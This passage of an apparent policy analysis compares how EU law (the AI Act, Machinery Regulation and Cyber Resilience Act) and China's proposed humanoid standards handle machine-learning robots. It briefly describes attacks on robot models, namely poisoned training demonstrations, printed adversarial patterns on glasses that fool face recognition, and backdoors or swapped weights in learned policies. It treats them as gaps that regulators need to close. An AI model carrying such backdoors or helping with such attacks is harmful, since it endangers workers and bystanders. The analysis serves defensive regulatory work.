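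| Extra duties for self-evolving control systems | Only if the term covers frozen models | Only if the term covers frozen models |
| Assessment by a notified body because of the AI | No | Yes, if the term covers frozen models |
| AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI | Do not apply | Do not apply |
| New AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | Not yet, and probably never for the policy | Not yet, but later sales of the stop may have to meet them |
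| Cyber Resilience Act: reports of exploited flaws and severe incidents | Apply | Apply |
| Cyber Resilience Act: security requirements | Not until 11 December 2027 | Not until 11 December 2027 |

The AI Act's bans and its duty to support staff in learning about AI still apply to both versions. But no rule in force in March 2027 would specifically require the company to check its demonstrations for poisoning or test the policy against printed patterns. The company would have to infer the need for both from the general wording of section 1.2.1. Leaving machinery in Section A would not have helped these two arms, because the AI Act's duties for regulated products would not have started before August 2028.

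A robot arm sold in March would have to meet the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements only if someone substantially modified it after those requirements took effect. Arms of the same type sold after August 2028 are harder to classify. Under the AI Act, a company may keep selling a type of high-risk system already on the market if it does not significantly change the design. The amendments to the Machinery Regulation contain no such rule, so the delegated acts would have to provide one. They should also specify whether new weights count as a design change. If they do not count, a company could sell a 2027 type for years while retraining its policy every month.

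### When ordinary cybersecurity counts as AI cybersecurity

The same regulation copied a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act into the AI Act. Under this rule, a high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15. According to the regulation's recitals, this holds only "in so far as those requirements are covered" by the EU declaration of conformity, the maker's signed statement that its product meets the law.

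The rule no longer applies directly to robots that are high-risk only because they are machines or have AI safety components, since Article 15 no longer applies directly to them either. It still matters for robots with a use that the AI Act separately lists as high-risk. One example is a patrol robot that identifies people by their faces, because the Act lists remote biometric identification. Article 15 will apply to that function from 2 December 2027, and the Cyber Resilience Act's security requirements will apply from 11 December.

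Suppose the patrol robot's maker signs its updates, encrypts its connections and gives every robot its own password. An intruder then walks past wearing glasses with a printed pattern, and the model mistakes him for the site manager. None of the maker's measures has failed. If they were enough to satisfy Article 15, the maker could comply through ordinary security alone and leave the model open to this attack.

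The rule does not permit this if authorities apply it as written. Article 12 of the Cyber Resilience Act requires the declaration to demonstrate the level of cybersecurity set by Article 15 of the AI Act, and that article names adversarial examples. According to a recital in the Cyber Resilience Act, the risk assessment for a high-risk AI system should also consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A declaration based only on standards for passwords and updates would not cover the glasses, so the presumption should not extend to them. The robot must separately meet the AI Act's requirements on accuracy and robustness.

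For most products, the maker carries out the assessment and signs the declaration, which is usually a page or two naming the laws and standards applied. An official who sees a reference to the Cyber Resilience Act may not ask whether anybody tested the face-recognition model. That risk would be smaller if the Commission cited prEN 18282, because an official could then look for the standard in the declaration. The Commission could also repeat the equivalence rule in its delegated acts for machinery. If it does, it should require the declaration to state which attacks on the model the maker assessed.

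### Duplicate assessment and the danger of a gap

Manufacturers had a practical reason to want one law. A camera system that detects people near a machine would have come under both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from EUROGIP, a French body concerned with occupational risks, explains that the change should spare manufacturers from having to assess the AI component and the complete machine separately. It was also unclear how the two laws would fit together. The European Commission's *8th meeting of the Commission Expert Group on Machinery* (2025) records that Ireland asked in April 2025 whether manufacturers would need separate notified bodies for machinery and AI, and that the Commission had no definitive answer.

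The safety argument for the change is better than the one about cost. If one law covers both the model and the machine, the maker has to analyse how a poisoned recording could lead to an injury. Separate standards do not ensure that anyone does this.

EUROGIP accepts that lawmakers meant to reorganise the duties rather than abolish them, but points out that the result depends on what the delegated acts contain. If machinery had stayed in Section A, the AI Act's duties would have begun automatically in August 2028. Now they depend on the Commission finishing its acts in time and on neither Parliament nor the Council objecting. If the acts are late, makers will have only the regulation's general requirements to follow.

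At the 2025 meeting, ANEC, which represents consumers in standardisation, asked how committees working under different laws would avoid gaps between AI and cybersecurity. The representative of CEN and CENELEC replied that he knew of no machinery committee working specifically on AI, and suggested this might be because few machines seemed to use AI-based safety systems. That was a reasonable explanation in 2025, but because the committees had not begun this work, the people who now have to write the standards started late.

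The change also affects how authorities check assessors. A notified body that assesses high-risk AI in Section A products must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and the authorities then examine its competence in AI. The new list of AI product categories for these designations leaves out machinery. Notified bodies for machinery have set up their own working group on AI safety features, but the delegated acts, which add requirements for products, may not set any for assessors. A body with decades of experience with presses could therefore approve a machine-learned stop function without showing that it can check for backdoors.

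Finally, the AI Act protects fundamental rights as well as health and safety, while the Commission's task for machinery is to add "health and safety requirements". Bias in a model that detects people is a safety matter if it means a robot arm fails to stop for workers with darker skin. It is less clear that a robot filming workers all day is a safety matter. The AI Act still applies directly to AI that monitors and evaluates workers, since this is one of its listed uses, so the loss of protection is smaller than it first appears.

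These objections mostly concern how well the Commission does its work, and they do not show that machinery law is the wrong place for AI requirements. The Commission could meet several of them by keeping the AI Act's list of attacks word for word and by requiring notified bodies to prove they are competent in machine learning.

### China's proposed standard for humanoids

China is trying the more specific approach. On 2 December 2026, its Ministry of Industry and Information Technology announced a consultation on a mandatory national ethics standard for humanoid robots. *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026), a report in the state-run Global Times, describes it as a proposal to develop a standard, so the final requirements may still take some time. The consultation was due to close a week after the announcement, according to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026).

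The reported rules deal mainly with how humanoids treat people. A robot would have to identify itself as a robot for as long as it is switched on. It could not encourage users to become emotionally dependent on it, and users would have to confirm any intimate physical contact in advance. Owners could switch off its emotional mode with one touch. Makers would have to encrypt stored biometric data, and all data on a robot would have to be permanently erased when it is scrapped.

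Global Times says the standard would cover algorithms, but reports no specific requirement for them. The only protection against tampering it mentions is a unique, tamper-proof identifier for each robot. That would help investigators establish which robot hurt someone and who made it. It would not show whether someone had replaced the robot's weights, because it identifies the machine, not the model. A humanoid that identifies itself correctly and asks for consent could still have a backdoor in its model.

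HeadTopics' *China Proposes First Mandatory Ethics Rules for Humanoid Robots*, a reposted news report, adds that the robot makers Unitree, AgiBot and UBTech took part in the drafting. These companies know the machines well, but they have an interest in rules their products can already meet.

Separate guidelines from China's science ministry come closer to the Machinery Regulation. Xinhua's *China releases ethical guidelines for intelligent robot research, development* (2026) reports that developers should provide for manual intervention and the transfer of control, so that people can suspend, adjust or end a robot's operation when necessary. This resembles the European requirement that self-evolving machines remain correctable, although the Chinese guidelines are not binding.

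Requirements for the model itself may come from elsewhere in China's programme. One of the six parts of the country's standards system for humanoid robots, published in February 2026, covers the data lifecycle and the training and deployment of models, the Chinese news site Huanqiu reported. In August the industry ministry proposed at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, according to RTHK's *China moots at least 100 standards for humanoid robots* (2026).

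A standard for one kind of robot can deal with matters that a general law would miss, such as emotional dependence or a fall after an emergency stop, but it is poorly suited to rules about training data. A company can install the same learned policy in a humanoid and in a wheeled robot with two arms, and a backdoor in the policy would then be in both. If only the humanoid standard required a check of the training data, the company could sell the wheeled robot without one. Rules for the model therefore belong in a text that applies to every machine using it, while a standard for each kind of robot can set limits on that robot's movements.

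### How learned policies could come into scope

Under current EU law, the Commission can extend the list of machinery that needs special assessment, and could add robots with learned policies. It bases such decisions partly on accident data, which member states had to supply by July 2025 and must supply again every five years. By April 2026, the contractor analysing the first set had found that the national data were inconsistent and gave limited detail. Participants in the Commission's expert group wanted to know whether the machine itself had been at fault in each accident.

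Accident data are a poor guide to the risks of robots that use machine learning, because few of these robots are in use, whereas such data work well for circular saws, which injure many people in similar ways. The next set of accident data is not due until 2030, and it would show a problem with the robots only after people had been hurt.

Lawmakers could instead change the condition that excludes these robots. The requirements for high-risk AI could apply to any learned policy that can move a machine close to people, whether or not the machine needs assessment by a notified body. Makers could be exempt from some of the training-data duties if they show that the robot could not injure anyone even if a hostile program replaced the policy. Makers of well-guarded robot arms would then have less paperwork than makers of robots such as humanoids, whose safety limits cannot yet prevent a bad model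 from causing injury.
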